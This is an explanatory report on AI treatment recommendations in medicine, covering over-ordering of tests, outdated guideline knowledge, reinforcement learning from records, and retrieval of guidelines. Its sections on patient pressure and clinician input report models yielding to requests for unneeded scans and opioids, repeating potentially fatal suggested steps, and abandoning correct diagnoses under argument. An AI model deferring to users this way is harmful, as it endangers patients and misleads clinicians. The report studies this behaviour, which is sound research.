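Language models also tend to recommend more care than doctors do. The best measurement is a study in *NEJM AI* led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and had each write a plan. They then priced every test and referral in the AI plans and the treating physicians' documented plans at 2026 Medicare rates.

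The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Extra tests and referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines, and the recommendations of systems built for medicine were no more conservative than those of general chatbots. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the average plan cost ranged from $209 to $599 across the 20 general-purpose models.

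Much of the difference arose in the 66.5% of visits where the doctor had ordered no tests. Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests for anaemia, blood sugar, thyroid function and cholesterol. Telling the models to be careful with money reduced the cost, but it remained higher than the doctors'.

Part of this gap may come from the task. A physician who has examined a patient can wait and see them again next week, and may know that another doctor has already done the blood tests. A model that has to write a complete plan from one note can't wait for a second visit. Not all the extra orders were wasteful. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included orders the physician had left out. The cost study measured how much more the models recommended, so it can't show how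 patients would have fared under either plan.

An Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* had a more favourable result. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests*, reports that six commercial models recommended an unnecessary test in only 5.4% of cases, and that the errors were concentrated on questions where doctors also disagree. The two results can both be right, because judging whether a particular test is needed is a different task from writing a plan from scratch, where the model faces no penalty for adding a blood test.

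The Israeli researchers did not examine what happens when a patient insists. In the Hebrew article *Asking the chatbot whether to get tested?*, which appears to describe the same study, Gueta (2026) quotes a family doctor who says that models have become much better at resisting pressure but can still be persuaded in the end. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) supports this. It simulated emergency consultations in which patients pressed for care they didn't need, and models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. *SycoEval-EM* suggests that models may give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed ones. An opioid prescription has obvious dangers, whereas the harm from an unnecessary scan is small, slow and spread over many patients.

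### The clinician's own opinion

Clinicians who ask an AI tool for advice often tell it what they are already thinking. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much this changes the answer. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. Each model answered both from the case alone and after also reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis. Most of the next steps concerned diagnosis and managing the patient in the meantime, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about treatment choice.

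When the models were given only the case, their next steps shared three or more items with an expert clinician's list in 20.3% of runs. That rose to 53.8% after they were given the list. Their answers also included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but the expert's list contained that diagnosis, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had reasoned better or copied it.

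They then replaced the expert's notes with those of an imagined inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient at least once in 20 runs. GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 25.9% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

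The models often repeated a harmful step in some runs but not in others. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that the expert had suggested.

For three models, the researchers also added a statement of doubt to the clinician's notes, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". The statement restored much or all of the lost diagnostic accuracy and kept the benefit of good notes. It also sharply reduced how often models consistently repeated mildly or moderately harmful steps, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones.

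Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the models changed their diagnosis when the clinician argued against it. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched in 97.0% of runs. The GPT-5 versions with reasoning switched in only 5.6% to 7.3%. But a model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When these GPT-5 versions were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched to it in only about 27% of runs.

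So a tool's agreement is weak support for a plan that the clinician has already typed in. If the watchmaker's doctor had mentioned a plan to give both drugs, a model that answered "yes" might only have been repeating it. If a specialist mentions the board's decision in the question, the tool is also more likely to return the same decision, which can hide a disagreement. Clinicians can avoid both problems by asking the tool before giving their own opinion, as Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily.

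### Who the patient is, and how the case is worded

A recommendation can also change with details that should make no difference. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's social description, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

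That experiment compared models with themselves, while *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much physicians' answers change when a case is rewritten. GPT-4o rewrote cases from patients' online posts, cancer summaries and exam-style questions. Some versions switched or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender mattered medically. Others made the description more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

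On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in colourful language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 15.9 points. For these two models and Llama-3.3-70B, changing the tone reduced accuracy more than changing the patient's gender. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse.

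A rewrite might accidentally change a case's clinical meaning, for instance by making a pain sound more severe. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, across all four kinds of rewriting.

| | Change in accuracy |
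|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The comparison favours the physicians, because the researchers removed the cases in which the physicians' majority answer changed but kept those in which the models' answers changed. Still, this selection does not easily explain losses of 13 and 14 points on broad questions like whether someone needs to see a doctor. All five models are now old, and a language model wrote the rewrites, so real patients' wording might have larger or smaller effects.

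Accuracy on the original cases did not predict which models would be stable when the wording changed. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, was the least accurate of the five on the original text but changed the least when it was reworded.

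## Why do patterns learned from past text and past patients miss new treatments?

If regulators approved a new drug that lowered the watchmaker's risk of relapse without damaging his nerves, a tool could have every relevant fact about him and still recommend something else. The new drug would be rare in both the writing that language models learn from and the past prescriptions that record-based systems learn from.

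### How old text outweighs new text

A model's training text might contain 1,000 passages about which chemotherapy to give a certain kind of patient. In this example, 940 of them were written before a new drug was approved and recommend something else. Of the 60 written since, 45 prefer the new drug. The drug is the choice in 75% of the current passages but in only 4.5% of all the passages.

Training pulls the model towards the lower figure. If the model gives the new drug probability *q* whenever a passage is about to name the treatment, its average error is

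−[0.045 log *q* + 0.955 log(1 − *q*)]

The error is smallest, at about 0.18, when *q* is 0.045. It is about 1.34 when *q* is 0.75, which would reflect current opinion, so training would move the model away from the up-to-date answer.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't distinguish old passages from new ones. Real passages often contain clues to their date, such as a year or the name of another recent drug, and a model can learn that the new drug is more likely to appear after such clues. Later training on sample answers can also change how often the model recommends the drug. The 4.5% therefore doesn't predict how often a finished tool would recommend it. However, the clues are unreliable, and a clinician's question seldom mentions the date. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training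 text mixes material from different periods, and that a model may treat old and current recommendations as equally valid.

### Accuracy falls before the knowledge cutoff

The most direct test of this is TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions from *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers collected successive versions of guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and used language models to find recommendations that had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026. The researchers asked each question with the options in three different orders and gave the models being tested no documents to consult.

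The table shows how five of the 14 models answered. The last column combines "I don't know" with answers the researchers could not use.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |

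GPT-4o had the lowest score of the 14 models, mainly because it often answered "I don't know". When it gave either the current or the outdated recommendation, it gave the current one 86% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 (82%). A clinician might well prefer a tool that often answers "I don't know" to one that gives an outdated answer a quarter of the time, as MedGemma-4B did.

Guan and colleagues then sorted the questions by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp fall at the knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff were the whole problem, accuracy would have stayed level up to that date and then dropped. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text because they have had less time to be cited. That fits the invented example, but the researchers did not count how often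 each recommendation appeared. Questions about recent guidelines may also be harder for other reasons. The lack of a sharp fall may be partly because guidelines usually follow published trials, which a model can have learned about before the guideline existed.

A model may not be reliable all the way up to its developer's stated training cutoff. A treatment that entered the guidelines a year before that date may appear only rarely in the training data.

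Another result fits the frequency explanation less well. When the researchers asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, naming its year, the models were only about 25% to 54% as accurate as they had been on current guidelines. If older text always dominated, they should have been good at this. They often seem to learn a later recommendation without learning when it replaced the earlier one. To examine this, Guan and colleagues took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each version's recommendation was valid. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 1.8%. The other three models' answers never did.

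Connecting the models to search software helped little. The table gives accuracy on current guidelines with two such systems. The starting scores are higher than those above, apparently because they exclude questions the model did not answer.

| Model | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

Models may miss new treatments partly because they struggle to use new guidance even when they have it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models given updated guidance recognised the change more often than they fully applied it.

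### Outdated cancer knowledge

Cancer guidelines change especially fast. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main American guideline for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, goes through four to six versions a year, and the one for liver cancer one to three.

Even a change in how doctors classify a tumour can alter treatment. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Doctors classified this as stage IIIA until the end of 2024, and drugs followed by surgery were an expected option for that stage. Since January 2025 they have classified it as stage IIIB, which points to chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. A model that learned the old classification could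 recommend an operation that is unlikely to help.

Researchers wrote 1,992 cases from an American cancer registry to test how well models stage cancers by current rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct in 67.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.6% and GPT-5.4 in 65.1%. Because the errors could come from either outdated knowledge or ordinary reasoning mistakes, these scores don't measure the effect of old text alone. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, was correct in 54.5% of cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and in 62.6% of cases where they had changed less. Outdated knowledge would be expected to produce this gap, but rules that committees keep revising may simply be harder to apply.

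An older test shows outdated answers more clearly. Its lung cancer questions came from the 2024 guideline, and the researchers found that only 43.8% of the answers agreed with the latest version. A model that always followed the latest guideline should therefore match the old answer key on about 44% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it on 85.1% and GPT-5.4 on 82.1%, so they gave outdated answers to at least 41% and 38% of the questions, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 50.6%. Outdated knowledge may not explain all of these matches. The questions had been public since 2025, so the models may have seen the answers in training, and some questions may not have offered the newly recommended treatment as an option.

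Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 2,530 exercises built from the 2026 guidelines. The best version's accuracy on the registry cases rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, close to the much larger models, while its score on the old lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Targeted training can therefore replace some outdated knowledge. The drop also shows that a tool can score worse on an old test because it is up to date.

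### New and withdrawn drugs in myeloma

*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) shows what these errors looked like in treatment advice from earlier models. It tested five systems on 50 clinical scenarios in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that usually returns after treatment and for which regulators have approved many new drugs in recent years. Three of the systems were general models, namely OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other two were Myelo, a retrieval-based chatbot from the International Myeloma Foundation, and HopeAI, a commercial system that extracts and combines results from clinical trials. Three blood cancer specialists scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

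The systems frequently left out the new drug talquetamab in three scenarios where it was a suitable option. O1-preview, Claude and HopeAI also recommended the new drugs teclistamab and elranatamab too early, after two or three lines of therapy (successive courses of treatment). American regulators had approved them only for patients who had already gone through at least four. This error is harder to notice than an omission because the drug is real and current but recommended for the wrong patients.

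Claude, o1-preview, Gemini and Myelo also recommended belantamab mafodotin in at least one scenario each, although its maker had withdrawn it from the market. Claude and Myelo recommended a four-drug combination that regulators had not yet approved.

The specialists rated 82.0% of HopeAI's answers as mostly or completely accurate, compared with 64.7% for o1-preview, 58.7% for Myelo, 50.0% for Claude and 48.0% for Gemini. But some of the paper's authors are affiliated with HopeAI, the company that makes the system. The specialists' agreement about HopeAI's accuracy was also barely better than chance (average kappa 0.04), partly because nearly all of its scores were high.

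A more serious problem is that the paper dates all the systems' answers to June 2024 but gives 12 September 2024 as the date OpenAI released o1-preview. The date of the answers matters because it determines which drugs counted as current. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the general models could search the web. The omissions therefore can't be attributed to trained-in knowledge alone, and the scores are a poor guide to the models now in use. The specific errors are still a useful list of things to check when a tool gives advice on a disease whose treatments change quickly.

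### Treatments with too few outcomes

A language model may have learned about a new drug from a trial report, but a system that learns from patient records can't estimate the drug's effect if the records end before the drug was approved, because they include nobody who took it. The system's developers can leave the drug out or assume that it works like an older one.

Once a few patients have taken the drug, researchers can try to estimate what would have happened if everyone had. They weight each treated patient by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a similar patient would receive the drug. Each treated patient stands in for similar patients who got something else. If doctors gave the drug to 2 of 1,000 similar patients, *p* is 0.002 and each of the two has a weight of 500. The estimated death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether neither, one or both died. Estimates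 from many such databases would be correct on average, but the estimate from a single database depends almost entirely on two people.

The problem grows when treatment involves a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. In sepsis, a system that gives advice every four hours for three days makes 18 recommendations. If doctors had a 50% chance of making the same choice each time, a patient whose treatment matched all 18 would have a weight of 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

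A standard check for this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

Here *w* is each patient's weight. If all 500 patients in a study have the same weight, the effective sample size is 500. If 499 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 500, the effective sample size is 999² / 250,499, or about 4, so the study is roughly as precise as one with four patients.

Such collapses happen with real records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined a system for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was about 980 trillion.

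### When the sickest patients get the new drug

A larger database solves the problem of small numbers, but it does not correct for how doctors choose who gets a new drug. They often reserve it for patients who are very ill or have not responded to older drugs. The new drug can then look harmful because of which patients received it, a problem called confounding by indication.

In the following invented example, 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases die, whichever drug they take.

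| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 8 deaths among 80 | 2 deaths among 20 |
| Severe cases | 10 deaths among 20 | 40 deaths among 80 |
| All cases | 18 deaths among 100 | 42 deaths among 100 |

The crude death rates are 18% with the old drug and 42% with the new one, although the drugs are equally good. A system that learned from these crude rates would recommend the old drug to everyone.

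If the records include severity, inverse-probability weights correct the error. A mild case has a 20% chance of getting the new drug, so each of the 20 mild patients who got it has a weight of 5, and together they count as 100 patients. The 80 severe patients who got it each have a weight of 1.25 and also count as 100. The weighted death rate for the new drug is the average of 10% and 50%, which is 30%. The same calculation for the old drug also gives 30%.

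If nobody recorded severity, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of getting either drug, so all the weights are 2 and the rates stay at 18% and 42%. More patients would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The bias can also favour a new drug, for example if doctors first try it on people fit enough to tolerate it.

A randomised trial avoids both problems. Chance decides which drug each patient receives, so severity can't influence the choice, and with two equal groups every patient has a 0.5 probability of receiving each drug.

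### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from patient records is the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which sequence of actions leads to the highest reward. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

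The researchers split the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups by the patient's condition. For each group, the system could choose among up to 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It then learned which choices tended to lead from one group to another and eventually to survival or death.

In a test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, the system recommended less fluid and more frequent vasopressors than the doctors gave. Its choices had an estimated median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. The death rate was lowest among patients who had received doses close to its recommendations. But no doctor had seen those recommendations, so both results could reflect how doctors select patients for treatment, as in the Korean liver cancer registry.

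This system could not have discovered a new treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* notes that the system's training records came from 2001 to 2012. The researchers converted all vasopressors into equivalent doses of a single drug and removed options that doctors had rarely used. In 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended treatment.

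They had good reason for this restriction. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 criticism of such systems: for very ill patients, common treatments have consistently poor results, while a rare one may look excellent by luck. Suppose that half of these patients die whatever doctors do, and that ten rare treatments have each been given to five patients. Each treatment has a 6 in 32 chance (about 19%) of showing at most one death, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 87%. A program that picks the highest estimate will then probably recommend a treatment with no real advantage. Excluding rare treatments prevents this error, but it also excludes new treatments, which are rare at first.

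Critics also questioned how the researchers had estimated the system's value. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that if a system names one treatment at each step, the usual weighting counts only patients whose entire treatment matched the system's choices. Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by evaluating a version that followed its own recommendation 99% of the time. Jeter and colleagues then tried the evaluation method on a different model, with a smaller group of patients, and found that a policy of never giving drugs usually scored better than the doctors.

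In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading, because the method judged that policy only on the healthiest patients, who had needed none. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, since it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice could still have differed from the others in ways the records didn't show. The developers conceded that "little inference can be drawn" where the system and the doctors differ, which is where a clinician would want to know who was right. They also wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

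*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also warns against this kind of evaluation and does not use it, because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very highly. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with simulated sepsis patients, which let researchers check what a learned policy would actually do. The policy performed poorly, although estimates from the records had been favorable.

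### What later systems changed

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II, which scored better than both the doctors and the original system on three evaluation methods. All three methods still relied on past records, so they could all miss the same problems.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a change that is more useful to a doctor when the system's recommendation differs from specialist practice. Its system sorts treatments into those it accepts, those it rejects and those that aren't in the records, rather than naming a single treatment. A doctor considering a new treatment can then see that the system has no data on it, whereas a single recommendation would make it look as if the system had evaluated the treatment and found it worse.

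Researchers have also tried to deal with confounding directly. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, lists causal methods alongside reinforcement learning. In the stroke study, two estimates of the system's improvement at first differed by 0.055, well above the researchers' limit of 0.02. After they adjusted the outcome measure for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. This agreement is reassuring, but both estimates would be wrong if doctors had acted on something nobody recorded.

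None of these methods, including the one behind the sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, can supply outcome data for a treatment nobody has received.

### When caution about a new treatment is right

A tool should arguably be slow to recommend new drugs, since early results often look better than later ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of sacituzumab govitecan, which a 2024 European guideline advised doctors to consider for some patients with advanced cancer of the bladder or urinary tract. Tumours had shrunk substantially in 27% of previously treated patients, and American regulators had granted accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market before there is proof that it helps patients live longer. Later evidence did not show that it did. The drug lost its American approval for this cancer, and the 2025 guideline no longer recommended it. Doctors who had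 waited would have spared their patients the risk of severe diarrhoea and a dangerous loss of white blood cells.

A model with little text about the drug might also have left it out in 2024, which would have been fortunate. By 2025, most of the text about the drug would still have come from its promising period, so the same lag could have led a model to keep recommending it after specialists had stopped. Huang and colleagues present this as a possible failure and did not observe a model making it, but the myeloma systems both left out a useful new drug and recommended a withdrawn one.

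New evidence can also reverse established practice. Wu and colleagues cite NICE-SUGAR, a trial of blood sugar control in intensive care. Earlier evidence had suggested that tight control helped critically ill patients, but the trial found that it increased deaths. A tool that favoured the older, more familiar advice would have recommended the more dangerous treatment.

One experiment suggests that models accept good advice more reliably than they reject bad advice. Across 4,290 invented scenarios about HIV and diabetes care, GPT-4o endorsed 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of outdated ones. However, the researchers wrote the "outdated" recommendations by altering current ones, so the result may reflect a tendency to agree with plausible statements more than it reflects memory of old guidelines.

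How cautious a specialist should be about a new drug depends on how strong the evidence is. A specialist who hesitates over a drug with a 27% response rate should hesitate less once a large randomised trial shows that patients live longer on it. How often a drug appears in text or patient records doesn't measure the strength of that evidence. In the invented example, the new drug would have the same 4.5% share whether the 45 passages reported a large trial or repeated a company's press release. To check whether a tool's recommendation reflects caution or outdated information, a clinician can give it the trial results and ask again.

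## Does giving the tool current guidelines and literature correct its recommendations?

Giving a tool the current guideline usually improves its recommendations, and helps more than letting it search the web, but it doesn't correct all of them. A search can miss the right document or return an outdated one or one from another country, and models sometimes misapply even the right one.

### How retrieval works, and where it can fail

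In retrieval, software first turns the clinician's question into search queries. For the watchmaker, a query might be "chemotherapy after surgery, colon cancer in lymph nodes, nerve damage". Next, a search engine scores documents, or passages cut from them, by how well they match the query. Many systems convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the query's list, *q*, with each passage's list, *d*:

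similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The model then receives the highest-scoring passages along with the patient's details. These passages change the probability of each word in the model's answer, but the answer may still not follow them.

The score measures whether a passage is about the right topic, not whether its advice is still valid. A 2019 guideline on colon cancer and its 2026 replacement would discuss the same drugs and patients in similar words, so their scores could be almost equal. A British guideline and an American one could also have similar scores for this reason.

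For the watchmaker, the search might return only guidance on cancer that has spread to the liver, which doesn't apply to him. It might return the outdated 2019 edition of the right guideline, or a guideline from a country with different rules. Even if it returns the current guideline, the model might apply a paragraph about patients under 70 to him, although he is 74.

### When someone hands the model the right document

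The simplest experiments give the model the guideline directly, so it doesn't have to search for it. On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Within a week, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, asked GPT-4 about five invented patients whose cases covered topics on which the advice had changed. One was a 14-year-old girl with significant liver scarring that had not reached cirrhosis, the most severe stage. Only the new guideline recommended treating her.

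The researchers asked each question twice, first without the new guideline and then with the whole document attached. Seven physicians judged whether the answers agreed with the guideline. On average, they found agreement in 51% of the answers given without it and 91% of those given with it.

The 51% is surprisingly high, because GPT-4 should have failed most of the cases if it had simply repeated the 2015 advice. The old and new advice did overlap in places. For example, both guidelines accept entecavir for a man with osteoporosis and impaired kidneys. The physicians also agreed only moderately with one another on this question, and there were only five cases. Still, the test took place within days of the new guideline's publication, so GPT-4 could not have learned it in training. The 40-point rise is therefore good evidence that the document improved its answers.

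Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, took a similar approach to cancer drugs that target particular genetic changes in a tumour. They connected a language model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database on such treatments. According to Dana-Farber, the Boston cancer institute where they built the tool, it was 93% accurate on about 100 realistic queries. Chau (2026), in *Dana‑Farber Researchers Develop AI Assistant to Help Oncologists Navigate Precision Cancer Treatments*, reports that practising oncologists submitted those queries and that the tool was 95% accurate on artificial ones.

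The tool's task was to identify approved drugs that might suit a patient. A tumour board does this too, but must then choose among those drugs, or choose none, based on the patient's other illnesses and wishes. The tool's 93% score for identifying drugs is therefore weak evidence of how often it would agree with a board's final choice.

In both studies the researchers chose the model's sources in advance, but a tool used in a clinic has to find the right document among many.

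### Google's test with *BMJ Best Practice*

The most detailed study of that problem is by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Google. It appeared in November 2026 and used 436 articles from *BMJ Best Practice*, 354 from the American edition and 82 from the international one.

Google's model Gemini 3 Flash read each article and extracted possible diagnoses, tests and complications. It also turned the treatment advice into a decision tree. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, unstable patients need an electric shock to restore the rhythm, while stable patients need drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. The model then invented two to four patients from each branch or extracted item and wrote an answer key based on the article. Automated checks compared the results with the source and sent faulty ones back for rewriting.

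This produced 32,621 cases from the American articles. The researchers drew 3,200 for the main test, with 800 each on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. They made another 630 cases from recommendations that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026, and used the 731 regional cases to compare the two editions. Specialists did not write or check the cases individually.

A grader scored every plan on four points:

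| Score | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent | Matches the recommendation, or is an acceptable alternative such as an equivalent drug |
| 3 | Minor deviation | Not the best choice but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A treatment the patient must not have, an unsafe dose, or a missed life-threatening sign |

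Adherence is the share of plans that scored 4. The grader was itself a Gemini model. It gave 178 of 200 AI plans the same score as physicians did. But the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same 200 plans, and the physicians had found a major deviation in only one of them, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the grader detects dangerous advice.

Google's models wrote the cases, answered them and marked the answers, which could have inflated the scores, and the researchers tested no other company's models. This matters less when comparing one model with and without a guideline, because the same grader marked both. The answer keys also came from the articles, so a model given the right article had the source of the key. A high score shows that the model could follow the document, not that the document's advice was best for the patient.

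The table gives adherence on the main test for the weakest and the strongest of the seven models.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Full articles it had picked by title | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts from articles it had picked | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right article in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
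| The right excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Across all seven models, web search added an average of 0.8 percentage points. Having the model write four plans and merge them added 2.2 points without giving it any new information, and doing both added 2.8. On these cases, models lost more by omitting things from a single draft than by lacking information from a web search. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that search added little because the models had already learned American guidance fairly well.

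A model read each case and chose up to five articles from a list of 354 titles. Gemini 3.8 Flash included the right article for 97.3% of the treatment cases but only 56.1% of the diagnosis cases. The titles are mostly names of conditions, and a patient with fatigue and weight loss could have any of dozens of them. Retrieval therefore works best once somebody has made the diagnosis. The web, with millions of pages of varying age and origin, is much harder to search than this list.

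Irrelevant articles may also lower adherence somewhat. Across the four kinds of case, Gemini 3.8 Flash included the right article about 83% of the time. Its adherence was 92.4% when it was given only the right article and 83.1% when it was given none. At those rates, its overall adherence would have been about 90.8% (0.83 × 92.4 + 0.17 × 83.1), but it was 88.9%. The other articles it picked may explain the two-point difference, although the cases for which it missed the right article may also have been harder. When it was allowed to pick up to nine articles, it found the right one more often, but adherence hardly improved beyond a limit of three.

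### New guidance and other countries' guidance

Web search helped more when a recommendation had recently changed. On the 630 cases about revised guidance, average adherence was 70.9% without help. Web search raised it by 4.6 points, less than a third of the 15.0-point gain from providing the updated article. Guan and colleagues also found that search systems did little to improve accuracy on TempoMed-Bench.

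One case concerned a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years. Older American guidance advised drugs at his blood pressure only if the risk was at least 10%. The 2025 guideline lowered that threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get a drug as well as advice on diet and exercise. A search on his condition can easily return pages with the old threshold. When the researchers gave the models the superseded article, every model adhered less to the current guideline than it had with no article.

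The regional cases show a bias towards American practice. American guidelines advise a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for people aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, regardless of their calculated risk. The international edition follows British guidance and routinely offers one only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. A 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a risk of 4.5% should start a statin in the United States but not in Britain.

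Although the prompts named the region, the models scored 11.1 points higher on average on the American versions of these cases. Web search raised adherence by 4.2 points on the international versions and lowered it by 0.4 points on the American ones. Giving the models the matching international article raised adherence on the international versions by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, but a 5.4-point gap between the regions remained. Giving them the other region's edition sharply reduced their scores on both versions.

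In some answers, the models referred to the National Health Service or to calling 999, the British emergency number, but applied criteria more typical of American practice. A British doctor can't assume from such wording that a recommendation follows British guidance.

### When the model misapplies the right document

Gemini 3.8 Flash still fell short in 7.6% of the main cases when given the right article in full, compared with 3.8% when given the right excerpt. A full article covers many kinds of patient, and the model sometimes followed a rule meant for a different kind of patient.

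In one case, a patient's back pain came from a compressed nerve that had also weakened the foot. The article given to the model calls for an immediate MRI when there is such weakness. The model ordered the scan in most runs when it saw only the relevant excerpt, but with the whole article it usually postponed or declined the scan, applying the rule for uncomplicated back pain that has lasted less than six weeks.

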